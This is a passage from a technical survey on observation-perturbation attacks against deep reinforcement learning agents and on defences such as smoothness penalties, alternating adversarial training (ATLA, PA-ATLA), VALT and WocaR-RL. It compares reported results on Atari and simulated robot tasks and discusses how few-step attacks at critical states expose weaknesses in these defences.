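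Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, show how to find the worst case exactly in a small environment. They replace the policy's one action in each state with every action an attacker could force. A model checker, a program that computes exact probabilities over every possible run, then finds the attacker's best choices. In their example, an agent moves among positions 0 to 4 and never enters position 2. If an attacker can shift the reported position by one, the worst-case probability of entering position 2 rises from 0 to 1, and the attacker only has to alter the observation at position 1. The method needs a complete model of the environment, so it would be hard to apply to a car with a camera.

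Some actions are fatal only because a particular policy can't recover from them, and retraining might teach it to, but other actions lead to states from which no policy can recover. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) define a dead end as a state from which a bad outcome is certain whatever the agent does next. They looked for such states in the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, and estimated that 12% of the treatments given to patients who later died had reduced the chance of survival, in some cases as early as 24 hours before death. The decisive mistake can therefore come long before the visible failure, so a designer who studies only the last few steps before a crash may protect the wrong ones.

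### Four ways to stop a one-step attack

The attack works only if the agent reaches the vulnerable state, receives the altered observation and responds with the fatal action. A designer can interfere with this sequence in four ways.

The designer can make the fatal action harder to force. In the invented steering example, an attacker with a radius of 0.30 could show the car a position of −0.15, which is past the −0.1 threshold for steering right. If training moves that threshold to −0.2, the same attacker can no longer force the action. But a car that is really at −0.15 will then drive straight on when it should steer back towards the centre.

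Another possibility is to keep the agent out of states where one mistake is fatal, for example by teaching the car to take corners more slowly. Neider, Weinert and Zimmermann (2017), in *Synthesizing Optimally Resilient Controllers*, work out how to do this in games played on a graph, where a disturbance can override the controller's move. They give each state a rank, which is the number of disturbances needed to defeat the best possible controller from there:

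1. States that are already lost get rank 0.
2. If a single disturbance can move the game from a state to one of rank r, the state gets a rank of at most r + 1.
3. If the opponent can force the game into a state of rank r, or the controller can't win without risking such a state, the current state gets a rank of at most r.
4. The algorithm repeats these updates until no rank changes.

The controller then avoids lower-ranked states wherever it can. Unlike an attack experiment, this calculation gives the exact minimum, but only when the designer has the whole graph. Avoiding disturbances is also not always enough. In one of Neider and colleagues' examples, the controller can escape every disturbance by staying in one state forever, but it then never achieves its goal.

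The designer can also repair the observation before the policy uses it, perhaps by comparing it with earlier readings or with another sensor. The policy itself may then remain as easy to fool as before. But a detector has only one chance to catch a one-step attack, so catching most altered observations may not be enough.

Finally, the agent can choose an action that is safe in every state it could plausibly be in. A driver who can't tell which side of the centre line the car is on might slow down and hold a steady course. Fatemi and colleagues propose a related rule for risky treatments, that a policy should choose a treatment at most 20% of the time if it has at least an 80% chance of leading to a dead end or to death. Their rule assumes that the agent knows the patient's state. Under an observation attack, the agent would have to apply the rule to the worst state consistent with what it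 observes, and sometimes no action is safe in every possible state.

### Do only a few states need protection?

A designer has to deal with every vulnerable state, even if an attacker needs only one step, because the attacker can succeed by finding any one of them. Needing only one attacked step therefore doesn't mean that only a handful of states need protection.

Suppose the most damaging alterations in four different states on a lap would lose the car 45, 44, 43 and 42 points. If the designer fully protects the first three states, the attacker moves to the fourth, and the worst loss falls only from 45 to 42. Protecting a few states works well only when the possible losses in the remaining states are much smaller. The corner that Sun and colleagues' one-step attack most often targeted lasted about thirty steps, so the attacker may have had up to thirty or so steps to choose from in that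 corner alone.

*Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2024) defines a state's safety margin as the number of consecutive random actions an agent can take while its expected loss stays, with high confidence, within a chosen limit. For an A3C agent playing the Atari game Beamrider, the 5% of moments with the smallest margins contained 47% of the agent's losses. A human supervisor who watched only those moments could potentially prevent almost half of the losses.

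This is a good result for ordinary mistakes, whose timing doesn't change to avoid supervision. An attacker can choose to strike at unsupervised moments, where 53% of the losses occurred. Ranking states by the average loss from random actions can also miss the states an attacker would target. Suppose one of seven steering positions loses the car 70 points and the other six lose nothing. A random choice loses 10 points on average, but an attacker who can force the worst position causes the full 70-point loss. A state where every position loses 15 points would rank as more critical, even though an attacker could do far less damage there.

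Retraining creates a further problem because the list of critical states was computed for the old policy. A car that learns to take one corner more slowly may reach the next from a different position and angle. States that were harmless may become dangerous, and some of the protected ones may never occur again. The designer therefore has to recompute the action values after each round of training, including in states that the agent reaches only under attack.

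The inference can still hold in some tasks. If every route passes through one narrow doorway and the agent can recover from mistakes anywhere else, protecting the policy there may be enough. To test this, the designer can train a new few-step attacker against the protected policy and let it choose when to attack. Replaying the old attack at the old steps would test only the states the designer had already protected.

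## Retraining on attacked observations

The most common defence against observation attacks is adversarial training, in which the designer attacks the agent during training. The idea came from image classification, where a picture of a dog still shows a dog after an attacker alters it, so the designer can add the altered picture to the training data with the correct label. An agent has no such labels, so it has to learn from its rewards how to act when an observation may be false. False observations also affect which states it reaches and what it can learn there.

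### The first retraining experiments

In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, Kos and Song trained an A3C agent until it played Pong at its best, then continued training while altering every frame with either random noise or FGSM with a radius of 0.001 or 0.005. They then froze the agent and tested it with FGSM on every frame, at radii up to 0.01. When the training alterations were strong enough, the agent withstood the test attack, even at radii larger than the one it had trained on.

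Kos and Song warned that slower attacks, which use optimisation to find an alteration, might still succeed. They also mapped the actions the network chose when they changed a single frame slightly in different directions. Retraining did not smooth this map and seemed to fragment it further. They reported their value-guided attack only against the original agent, so the experiments don't show whether retraining helps against a timed attack.

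Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, trained DQN agents on Breakout and Pong until they were playing close to their best, then continued training while altering each observation with probability p, using FGSM with a radius of 0.004. When p was 0.2 or 0.4, the agents' returns fell for a while and then recovered. When p was 0.8 or 1, they did not recover before the experiment ended. Behzadan and Munir suggest that recovery is delayed because DQN learns from random samples of past experience stored in a replay buffer, so the agent can't adapt until the buffer contains enough altered observations.

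The recovered agents played almost as well as before on accurate observations. They also did better than ordinary agents when Behzadan and Munir attacked every frame with the same method and radius.

This was an early test of intermittent attacks, but they were applied only during training and at random times. On a 400-step lap, an attack with p = 0.2 would alter about 80 observations, and any given critical observation would be altered in only a fifth of laps. Even then, the attack would push the agent away from its preferred action without aiming for the most harmful one. An agent trained this way gets little practice against an attacker who waits for the corner and forces a particular mistake.

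### Why retraining failed against stronger attacks

Zhang and colleagues repeated this kind of retraining in 2020 and tested it with stronger attacks. They altered half of a DQN agent's training frames in Pong, then attacked every frame with ten steps of PGD at a radius of 1/255, almost the same radius Behzadan and Munir used. The retrained agent scored −21, the lowest possible and no better than an agent with no defence. Its score without an attack also fell, from 21 to about 10.

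In the robot tasks, retraining ruined some agents' performance even when they were not under attack. In Hopper, an ordinary PPO agent earned a clean return of 3,168, while one trained with attacks on half its steps earned 174 and one trained with attacks on every step earned 6.

One likely cause is that altered observations make the agent act badly, so it ends up in poor states and learns mostly from those. One altered observation may also stand for several true states that need different actions, so the rewards that follow it seem inconsistent.

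The training attack also used a poor objective. PPO learns the value of states but not of actions, so the attack searched for the nearby observation with the lowest estimated value. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this observation may not be the one that leads the agent to its worst action.

A later test suggests that retraining could have avoided the collapse but would still have left the agent vulnerable to attack. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, an agent retrained with a similar attack kept a clean return of 2,755 in Hopper, but it earned 291 under the most damaging of six attacks, less than half of what an undefended agent earned. In all of these tests, the attacker could alter every observation.

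### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang and colleagues argued that designers had borrowed a method from classification without working out what problem the agent faced. They described that problem as a state-adversarial decision process. It has the usual states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, plus a set B(s) of observations that the attacker may show the agent when the true state is s. For a fixed policy, the value of a state under the worst attack satisfies:

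V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) · E[R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′)]

The false observation ŝ affects only the choice of action. If the task is small enough, repeating this calculation until the values stop changing gives the worst-case return of any fixed policy.

The attacker in this model has no step budget, so the model covers few-step attacks only indirectly.

Zhang and colleagues' three-state example shows why no single policy may be best in every state. Action 1 earns a point per step in states 2 and 3 but nothing in state 1, where only action 2 earns a point. The attacker can make any state look like any other. With γ = 0.99, the policies have these values:

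| Policy | Without an attacker | Under the worst attack |
|---|---|---|
| Best action in each state | 100 from every state | 0 from every state |
| Random choice | 50 from every state | 50 from every state |
| Always action 1 | 0 from state 1, 100 from states 2 and 3 | 0 from state 1, 100 from states 2 and 3 |

To keep the full 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must always take action 1 there. If it sometimes took action 2 on observing state 1, the attacker could show it state 1 while it was in state 2 or 3. Any gain in state 1 therefore means a loss in the other two, and no policy that relies only on the current observation is best in all three.

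### A penalty for changing the action

Zhang and colleagues had proved that the loss from an attack is limited by how far an alteration can shift the policy's action probabilities. They turned this result into a penalty and added it to the ordinary training objective:

training loss = ordinary loss + κ · Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of D(π(s), π(ŝ))

D measures the difference between the agent's responses to the true and altered observations, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. For each state in a batch of experience, the algorithm searches for the alteration that changes the response most, then adjusts the network to reduce that change. Unlike the retrained agents, this agent learns about rewards from accurate observations.

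The penalty depends on the algorithm. For SA-PPO, their version of PPO, Zhang and colleagues penalised the squared distance between the average actions, scaled by the policy's randomness. For SA-DQN, their version of DQN, they penalised the network unless its preferred action led every alternative by a small margin under every allowed alteration.

Ordinary gradient steps cannot begin the search for the worst alteration at the true observation, because the difference and its gradient are both zero there. Zhang and colleagues either added random noise to the steps or computed an upper bound on the difference across all allowed alterations.

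With the upper bound, SA-DQN kept its full score of 21 in Pong when PGD altered every frame. In BankHeist, its return was 1,235 without an attack and 1,232 under one, while an ordinary agent's return fell from 1,308 to 56. The method also showed what share of the agent's actions no alteration within the radius could change: 100% in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner.

In the Pong games that Zhang and colleagues checked, an attacker limited to this radius could not change any action, whether it altered one frame or all of them. In BankHeist, the attacker might still be able to change some of the remaining 1.6% of actions, and we can't tell from the average whether any of those were critical.

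A related weakness is that the penalty adds up the policy's sensitivity across all the sampled states, while Zhang and colleagues' bound on the loss depends on the single state where the policy is most sensitive. Training can therefore greatly reduce the total while leaving a few states exposed, which may be all that a few-step attacker needs. Some later methods give critical states extra weight for this reason.

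SA-PPO also improved on ordinary PPO in the robot tasks. In Humanoid, the return under the strongest of five attacks rose from 884 to 6,074, and the clean return rose from 5,271 to 6,624. In Hopper, the return under attack rose only from 734 to 1,403. A larger penalty does not necessarily help. When a later experiment raised κ to 1 in Hopper, the clean return fell to 1,436, and the agent still did worse under attack than one trained with the method described next.

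### Training the agent and the attacker in turns

The smoothness penalty limits how much an action can change but ignores where the new action leads. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* therefore returned to training on altered observations, this time with an attacker that learns to reduce the agent's whole return. The method is alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA):

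1. The agent and the attacker both start as untrained neural networks.
2. The attacker stays fixed while the agent acts on altered observations. PPO updates the agent from the rewards it earns.
3. The agent then stays fixed while the attacker learns. The attacker sees the true state and proposes a change, which the algorithm cuts back to fit the attack radius. The attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's.
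4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, with one update for each network per round.

The strongest ATLA agents also had an LSTM, a network that carries information forward from earlier steps. Memory can help because one false observation may conflict with what the agent has just seen and done. But an agent with memory and no adversarial training was still fragile.

The results for Ant, a simulated robot with 111 numbers in each observation, show how much each part contributed:

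| Training method | Clean return | Lowest return across six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5,687 | −872 |
| PPO with memory | 5,696 | −513 |
| ATLA without memory | 4,894 | 33 |
| ATLA with memory | 5,612 | 716 |
| Smoothness penalty only | 4,292 | 2,511 |
| ATLA with memory and the penalty | 5,359 | 3,765 |

In Ant, the penalty helped more than the learned attacker, but combining them worked best. In Hopper and Walker2d, ATLA with memory did slightly better than the penalty alone.

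For each method and task, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness. It then trained 100 to 200 new attackers against that finished agent and kept the lowest return. These attackers adapted to the agent, but they had no step budget, so they could alter every observation.

ATLA takes more training than ordinary PPO, with 5 million simulator steps instead of 2 million in Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah. With memory and the penalty, it reduced the clean return in HalfCheetah from 7,117 to 6,157. Robustness did not always improve steadily during training. One Hopper agent earned 3,181 under a strong attack when training was 80% complete, but 2,244 at the end.

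### A stronger attacker

Even hundreds of learned attackers had not found the worst case. An ATLA attacker has to choose a whole altered observation, which in an Atari game means thousands of pixel values. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* introduced PA-AD, which makes the attacker's task smaller by splitting it between a "director" that learns which way to push the agent's choice of action and an "actor" that computes an altered observation to produce that push.

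If the agent always takes its highest-rated action, the director chooses which action the agent should be led to take. The actor then uses the agent's own network to find the observation within the radius that most favours that action. If the agent chooses at random among actions, the director picks a direction in which to shift the probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far as the radius allows. The paper proves that at least one optimal attack always pushes to this limit. Like the ATLA attacker, the director learns to reduce the agent's whole return, so it can choose an attack that does little harm now but leads to greater harm later.

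In Atari, PA-AD's director chooses among at most 18 actions. A DQN agent normally scores 21 in Pong. With a perturbation radius of only 0.0002, PA-AD reduced that score to −21, while an attacker that had to learn the whole altered image reduced it only to 20.

PA-AD also revealed weaknesses in agents that had seemed robust. The Ant agent trained with ATLA, memory and the penalty had earned 3,765 against the strongest earlier attack, but only 220 against PA-AD at the same radius. Designers can run this attack on their own agents because they have access to the network it requires.

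PA-ATLA is a training method that replaces ATLA's attacker with PA-AD. In the table below, the first number is the clean return and the second is the lowest return across the attacks tested.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | Smoothness penalty | ATLA with memory and penalty | PA-ATLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 / 160 | 3,705 / 856 | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,449 / 1,529 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 / 804 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 4,178 / 2,248 |
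| HalfCheetah | 7,117 / −660 | 3,632 / 2,512 | 6,157 / 2,576 | 6,289 / 3,840 |
| Ant | 5,687 / −2,580 | 4,292 / −1,296 | 5,359 / 220 | 5,469 / 2,986 |

PA-ATLA had the best worst-case result in every task, and according to the paper it needed fewer training steps than ATLA. But its lead over the ATLA agent was largest against PA-AD, the attacker it had trained with. Against the older learned attacker, it did slightly worse than the ATLA agent in all four tasks. In Hopper, for example, it earned 1,529 to the ATLA agent's 1,772. A designer should test a retrained agent against attackers it did not train with.

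These attacks could again act at every step. But a director can effectively skip a step by naming the action the agent would have taken anyway, so a well-trained director could in principle find a damaging few-step attack at the same radius. The returns don't show how many alterations mattered, so an agent could have failed because of one mistake or hundreds.

### Training without a separate attacker

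ATLA and PA-ATLA both need extra simulator time to train the attacker, and they rely on algorithms such as PPO, which learn from fresh experience and then discard it. Off-policy algorithms such as soft actor-critic (SAC) store experience and reuse it, so they usually need far fewer steps. But off-policy algorithms are hard to combine with alternating training because the attacker learns from experience with one version of the agent, and the agent keeps changing.

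Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) avoid using a separate attacker in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*. The attacker's reward is the negative of the agent's, so its value function is too, and they can calculate it from the agent's value estimates. They call this approach virtual alternative training (VALT).

For a true state s and a possible false observation s̃, let V(s,s̃) be the value of being in s while acting as if in s̃. The method assigns each false observation a probability:

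ν(s̃|s) ∝ p(s̃|s) · exp(−V(s,s̃)/α)

Here p is uniform over the observations within the attack radius. The imagined attacker behaves almost like random noise when α is large, and concentrates on the observations that would do the most damage when α is small. The agent uses this attacker to estimate its future returns and improve its policy, without any extra steps in the simulator.

Nakanishi and colleagues call this version VALT-SOFT. A second version, VALT-EPS, mixes random noise with the single worst observation, which it approximates with PGD. The next table gives the lowest return across all the attacks they ran. Each attack could alter every observation, and some attackers trained specifically against the finished agent.

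| Task | Ordinary SAC | SAC with penalty | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT | ATLA with PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −51 | 2,026 | 4,647 | 3,584 | 3,504 |
| Hopper | 2,979 | 2,947 | 3,212 | 2,986 | 1,806 |
| Walker2d | 337 | 5,180 | 3,442 | 4,981 | 2,359 |
| Ant | −1,953 | 68 | 1,487 | 2,757 | 2,408 |

VALT used between 0.5 and 3 million steps, while ATLA used 10 million in three of the tasks and 20 million in Ant. Much of that difference comes from SAC, since ordinary SAC used as many steps as VALT. Nakanishi and colleagues also built an alternating method for SAC, which provides a more telling comparison. In HalfCheetah, that method took 6 million steps and had a worst return of 1,823, while VALT-EPS took 1 million steps and had a worst return of 4,647.

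The defence did not perform best in every environment. The plain smoothness penalty did better in Walker2d, and a PPO agent with that penalty reached 3,196 in Ant. In Hopper, undefended SAC did better than PPO with ATLA, so the choice of learning algorithm may matter more than the defence. VALT-EPS also had a much lower clean return than undefended SAC in HalfCheetah, at 6,027 compared with 10,985.

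Nakanishi and colleagues found that when VALT-SOFT collected all its experience in Ant from altered observations, the agent became too pessimistic and training failed. An even mix of accurate and altered observations generally worked well. Behzadan and Munir had run into the same training problem eight years earlier, and other researchers adjust the strength of the attack during training to avoid it.

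Few-step attacks were outside the aims of this work. Nakanishi and colleagues describe studies of attack timing, including Sun and colleagues' paper, as a separate line of research on efficient or stealthy attacks.

### Attackers weaker than the worst case

Training against the worst attacker can make an agent more cautious than it needs to be. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, point out that standard attackers can push an observation as far as possible in one direction, then as far as possible in the opposite direction at the next step. Real disturbances often change more gradually. Wind blowing southeast now will probably blow in a similar direction a moment later.

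They therefore studied temporally coupled attacks. If pₜ is the change to the observation at step t, the attacker must obey two limits:

‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄

In most of the tests, ε̄ was one fifth of ε. The attacker could still alter every observation, but each perturbation had to stay close to the previous one.

Their defence, GRAD, keeps a growing collection of agents and attackers. In each round, it does the following:

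1. It estimates how each agent performs against each attacker.
2. It computes a mixture of agents and a mixture of attackers such that neither side would gain by switching to another mixture of its existing members.
3. It trains a new agent against attackers drawn from the mixture, and a new attacker against agents drawn from theirs.
4. It adds both to the collection.

ATLA trains each agent only against the latest attacker, so the agent may forget how to handle an earlier one. GRAD keeps using earlier attackers whenever they belong in the mixture. Liang and colleagues tested GRAD on five robot tasks, with new attackers trained against each finished agent, and reported that it was more robust than earlier methods against both coupled and standard attacks. They proved that GRAD approaches an equilibrium when the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions and episodes have a limited length.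 The robots in their experiments had continuous actions, so the proof doesn't cover them. The underlying algorithm can also take exponentially long in the worst case.

Some agents trained with earlier defences did badly against coupled attacks, and tended to fall to one side when the attacker kept pushing in the same direction. A standard attacker can make all the changes a coupled attacker can, so if an agent withstands standard attackers but not a coupled one, the standard attackers failed to find an effective attack that was available to them. A coupled attacker has fewer options, which can make a good attack easier to learn.

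A few-step attack is almost the opposite of a coupled one, which has to change its perturbation gradually. If ε̄ is a fifth of ε, a coupled attacker who left the previous observation unaltered can change the next one by only a fifth of the radius. Reaching the full radius and returning to zero takes at least nine altered observations. Robustness to coupled attacks is therefore little evidence of robustness to few-step ones.

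In all of these papers, the main tests of retrained agents let the attacker alter every observation. A designer could adapt ATLA to few-step attacks by limiting how many steps its attacker can alter and telling the attacker how many remain, as Fan and colleagues did for their attack on simulated cars. During training, the agent would then see mostly accurate observations and might keep more of its clean return. But with one alteration in a 400-step lap, the agent would have few chances to learn from attacks, so training could be slow.

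Adapting after deployment would be even harder. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work in which a master agent detects an attacker and switches between several policies. Switching might help against an attack that lasts hundreds of steps, but if one false observation sends a car off the road, the master agent has no time to switch.

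## Extra protection and extra training at critical states

The smoothness penalty that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020 weights every sampled state equally. On a 400-step lap, the straights therefore count for much more than a 30-step corner, even if only the corner contains actions that can wreck the car. Few-step attacks suggest that designers should protect the policy most where a mistake does the most damage. Liang and colleagues built that idea into their 2022 method, WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning).

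### Estimating the worst case without an attacker

ATLA trains an attacker to find out how badly an agent can do. WocaR-RL instead trains an extra network, the worst-attack critic, to estimate the worst-case action value Q_worst from experience the agent has already collected. For each recorded step, training moves the critic's estimate towards the reward plus the discounted Q_worst of the most damaging action an attacker could force in the next state.

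Liang and colleagues proved that exact updates of this kind converge on the policy's true worst-case value. The agent then learns to prefer actions with both a high ordinary value and a high worst-case value. In the DQN version, the two values have equal weight by the end of training. This steers the agent away from the bomb, because the two routes have the same ordinary value but very different worst-case values.

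An agent that prefers safe routes can still have a network that is easy to fool. WocaR-RL therefore also keeps a smoothness penalty, but changes how much each state counts towards it.

### The importance weight

The weight of a state is the gap between its best and worst action values:

w(s) = max Q(s,a) − min Q(s,a)

Q is the ordinary action value, which assumes that nobody attacks after the current step. The algorithm multiplies each state's penalty by this weight:

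penalty = average over s of w(s) · max over s̃ within ε of D(π(s), π(s̃))

As before, D measures how much an altered observation changes the policy's response.

The invented steering values from the earlier example of how confidence can mislead an attacker also illustrate the weight w. On the straight, the three actions have values of 50, 45 and 45, so w is 5. In the corner, they have values of 50, 42 and 5, so w is 45.

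Suppose the worst alteration changes the policy's response by D = 0.2 in both states. The unweighted penalty is then 0.2 in each. The weighted penalty is 1 on the straight and 9 in the corner, so steadying the policy in the corner lowers the penalty far more than steadying it on the straight.

If a lap had 370 steps like the first and 30 corner steps like the second, the corner's share of the total penalty would rise from 7.5% to about 42%. But each corner step would account for only 1.4% of the total, so training could still leave one of them vulnerable to attack.

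### Results in Atari games

Liang and colleagues tested the DQN version on four Atari games with an attack radius of 3/255, or three grey levels in an 8-bit image. The table shows the average return under PA-AD, the strongest attack they ran. RADIAL-DQN is an earlier defence that trains the network to reduce an upper bound on its loss under attack.

| Game | Plain DQN | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN |
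|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −19.0 | 18.7 | 13.2 | 19.7 |
| Freeway | 4.7 | 9.5 | 10.8 | 12.3 |
| BankHeist | 102 | 489 | 508 | 754 |
| RoadRunner | 203 | 5,516 | 1,290 | 8,239 |

WocaR-DQN did best in every game, but the size of its lead varied. In Pong, it beat SA-DQN by one point, which is less than the variation between episodes. In BankHeist, its return fell from 1,220 to 754 under attack, while SA-DQN's fell from 1,245 to 489. At a radius of 1/255, that lead nearly disappeared, with returns of 1,096 for WocaR-DQN and 1,054 for SA-DQN. In RoadRunner, WocaR-DQN still lost more than 80% of its clean return.

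The PA-AD attackers trained against each finished agent with access to its network, so they could adapt to the defence. But they could also alter every frame, so these results don't show how the agents would do against an attacker who alters only one or two well-chosen frames.

### How much does the weight contribute?

The Atari scores reflect the combined effects of the worst-case values, the smoothness penalty and the importance weight, w(s). To isolate the weight's effect, Liang and colleagues removed only w(s) from the PPO version of WocaR-RL and tested the result on four robot tasks. They report, in charts, that the agents became less robust in all four, especially against attackers that learn. Adding w(s) to SA-PPO made it more robust.

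This experiment is the most direct evidence that extra protection at critical states helps, but it doesn't explain the gain from 489 to 754 in BankHeist, because it used different tasks and a different weight. PPO has no network for ordinary action values, so the PPO version sets w(s) to V(s) − min Q_worst(s,a), the state's ordinary value minus its lowest worst-case action value.

Liang and colleagues attribute most of the PPO version's robustness to the worst-case values. The behaviour of the Walker2d robots fits that explanation. The WocaR-RL robot learned to lower its body, while the one trained with PA-ATLA learned to hop on one leg. A robot with a low stance is probably less likely to fall after a wrong action, even if its network is easy to fool.

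*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports that the existing implementation of WocaR-RL leaves out the importance weight and uses a radius of 0.01 in every robot task to compute which actions an attacker can force. The test attacks used radii between 0.05 and 0.15. The charts in the WocaR-RL paper may have come from other code, but a designer who runs the existing implementation will not be using the method that paper describes, and its critic will underestimate what the attacker can do.

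### WocaR-RL against 2,328 attackers

Andam and colleagues wrote their own version of WocaR-RL and compared it with other defences on three robot tasks. They trained 2,328 attackers against each agent, varying the training settings and random seeds. Liang and colleagues had trained 100 attackers for each attack that uses reinforcement learning, and 30 for an attack guided by a learned value function.

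Andam and colleagues tried 432 configurations of PA-AD against six defences, and the strongest 5% against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. A designer who reuses settings that worked on an older defence could therefore conclude that an agent is robust when the attacker was just badly tuned. But thorough testing takes a lot of computation. The full set of attackers took about 1,382 CPU-hours for each defence and task.

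In this first comparison, they tested WocaR-RL without the smoothness penalty to isolate the effect of its worst-case values. This also removed the importance weight, which works only through the penalty. A second paper from the same month, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), put the penalty back.

The two papers also introduce new defences. Advis uses ordinary episodes to estimate the agent's return under attack, giving more weight to episodes whose actions an attacker would have made more likely. RaC, short for "robustness as a constraint", strengthens the penalty during training when the estimated loss under attack exceeds a chosen share of the clean return, and weakens it otherwise. RaC-SA estimates that loss from the smoothness penalty alone, while RaC-Radial also counts the harm from actions an attacker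 could make more likely.

The table gives the lowest return against any of the attackers.

| Task | Penalty alone | WocaR-RL without penalty | WocaR-RL with penalty | Advis | RaC-SA | RaC-Radial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,796 | −89 | 4,397 | 4,111 | 4,802 | 3,728 |
| Hopper | 1,129 | 596 | 1,151 | 1,569 | 1,074 | 1,487 |
| Walker2d | 401 | 185 | 4,444 | 2,155 | 3,866 | 4,644 |

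With the penalty, WocaR-RL is still competitive in HalfCheetah and Walker2d, but it barely improves on the penalty alone in Hopper. At least one newer method beats it in every task, although none is best in all three. RaC-Radial's lead in Walker2d is small compared with the variation between episodes.

Without the penalty, WocaR-RL did worse than the penalty alone in all three tasks. This conflicts with Liang and colleagues' view that the worst-case values accounted for most of the improvement. In Walker2d, neither part did well alone, but together they raised the lowest return to 4,444.

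Andam and colleagues define the added penalty as a plain average over states, without the importance weight w(s). The improvement in the comparison therefore shows that smoothness helps, but not whether extra smoothness at critical states helps further.

Liang and colleagues originally reported a lowest return of 2,390 in Hopper, about twice the new figure. The new tests used a later version of the simulator, new code and many more attackers, any of which could have contributed to the drop. Even the new figures may be too high, because Andam and colleagues used the same attackers both to choose which agent to report and to score it.

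### An average can hide one exposed state

The second paper also revises Zhang and colleagues' bound on how much an attack can reduce the return. It corrects the constant α to 2/(1−γ)² times the largest reward. When γ is 0.99, this changes α from 19,802 to 20,000 times the largest reward. The paper also replaces the policy's sensitivity in its most sensitive state with its average sensitivity over the states the agent visits, because training reduces that average.

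The new bound is still weak against a few-step attack, because the average sensitivity can be very low without limiting the damage from a single alteration. If an attacker can completely change the car's response at step 105 of the lap and nowhere else, that step adds only about 0.0035 to the average after discounting. Multiplying by 20,000 gives a possible loss of about 70 times the largest reward, which is the most any attacker could take from that step onwards.

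### Does a large value gap mark the attacker's target?

The importance weight w(s) is based on the assumption that an attack is most dangerous where the ordinary action values differ most. This is partly right for an attacker who can make only one alteration. If the agent normally takes its highest-valued action, w(s) is the most it can lose from a single wrong action in that state, so a state with a small gap between action values is fairly safe.

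However, a large gap doesn't always mean an attacker can do much damage, because w(s) counts actions the attacker can't force. In the earlier steering example, the gap in the corner was 45, but an attacker with a radius of 0.10 could cause a loss of only 8 points. A state with a gap of 25 where the attacker could force a loss of 20 points would be a better target, but it would get a smaller weight.

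Multiplying the weight by D only partly corrects this, because D measures how much the policy's response changes, not whether the new action is harmful. RaC-Radial comes closer to the right quantity because it accounts for the harm from actions an attacker can make more likely.

When an attacker can make two alterations, a small gap no longer shows that an alteration is harmless. Suppose drifting wide before a corner makes the car lose one point if it then drives normally. The gap there is 1, so the penalty gives it almost no weight. But the first alteration is an important part of the attack if drifting wide puts the car where a second alteration, in the corner, would send it into the barrier.

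The weight in the PPO version accounts for later attacks, but it can err in the opposite direction, by being high where the choice of action makes no difference. Suppose the car is on a straight with an ordinary value of 50, and an attacker will reduce its return to 5 in the next corner whatever the car does now. Every action on the straight then has a worst-case value of 5, so the weight is 45 all along the straight.

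For a few-step attack, the designer could instead measure what the attacker gains by striking now rather than waiting:

gain = Q_n(s, π(s)) − min Q_{n−1}(s, a)

The minimum is over the forceable actions, and n is the number of alterations the attacker has left. The same values give a fixed policy's worst-case return under a step budget. A positive gain means the attacker does better by using an alteration in this state than by saving it. The designer would need a separate set of value estimates for each number of remaining alterations, which is manageable for a budget of five but not for one of 400.

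Poor estimates could make any of these weights unreliable. The lowest action value in a state usually belongs to an action that a trained agent almost never takes, so the estimate is based on little experience. States that the agent reaches only under attack may hardly appear in the training data. WocaR-RL recomputes its weights as the policy changes, which should help when the attacker moves to the next weakest state, but only if the agent has visited that state during training.

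A direct test would be to train two groups of agents that differ only in w(s), then train new attackers against each group with the same radius and budgets of one to five steps. In the experiments by Liang and colleagues and by Andam and colleagues, every attacker could alter every observation.

### Extra practice at decisive moments

Designers can also give the agent more practice in critical states. EDGE (Guo et al., 2021) helps find these states by learning to predict the final reward of a recorded episode and showing which time steps the prediction depends on most. StateMask (2023) trains a second network that replaces the agent's action with a random one wherever this leaves the final reward roughly unchanged. The important steps are those where the network keeps the agent's own action.

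*RICE* (2024) uses a redesigned version of StateMask to find the steps that contribute most to an agent's success or failure. It then continues training the agent from a mixture of the usual starting states and these critical states. For the car, some practice runs would start at the corner instead of the starting line. RICE improved agents more than the other refinement methods it was compared with.

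That is a gain in ordinary performance for agents whose training had stalled. It isn't evidence that the agents became harder to attack, and the extra training could make them either harder or easier to attack. A driving agent that practises from awkward positions in a corner may learn to recover from a wrong action, but it may also learn to take the corner faster, which leaves less room for error.

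StateMask ranks states using random actions, so it can miss a state where only one action is fatal. The safety margins that Grushin and colleagues measured have the same drawback for defence.

Still, restarting from critical states could help with training against few-step attacks, because an agent that faces one alteration per 400-step lap has few chances to learn. If practice runs start just before the corner and last 20 steps, the agent can face 20 attacks in the simulator time of one lap. The designer would need a simulator that can start from any chosen state, and would have to start some runs from states that the car reaches only after an earlier attack. Training would also have to include some full laps, so that the agent doesn't forget how to drive the rest of the track.

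### Decisive readings

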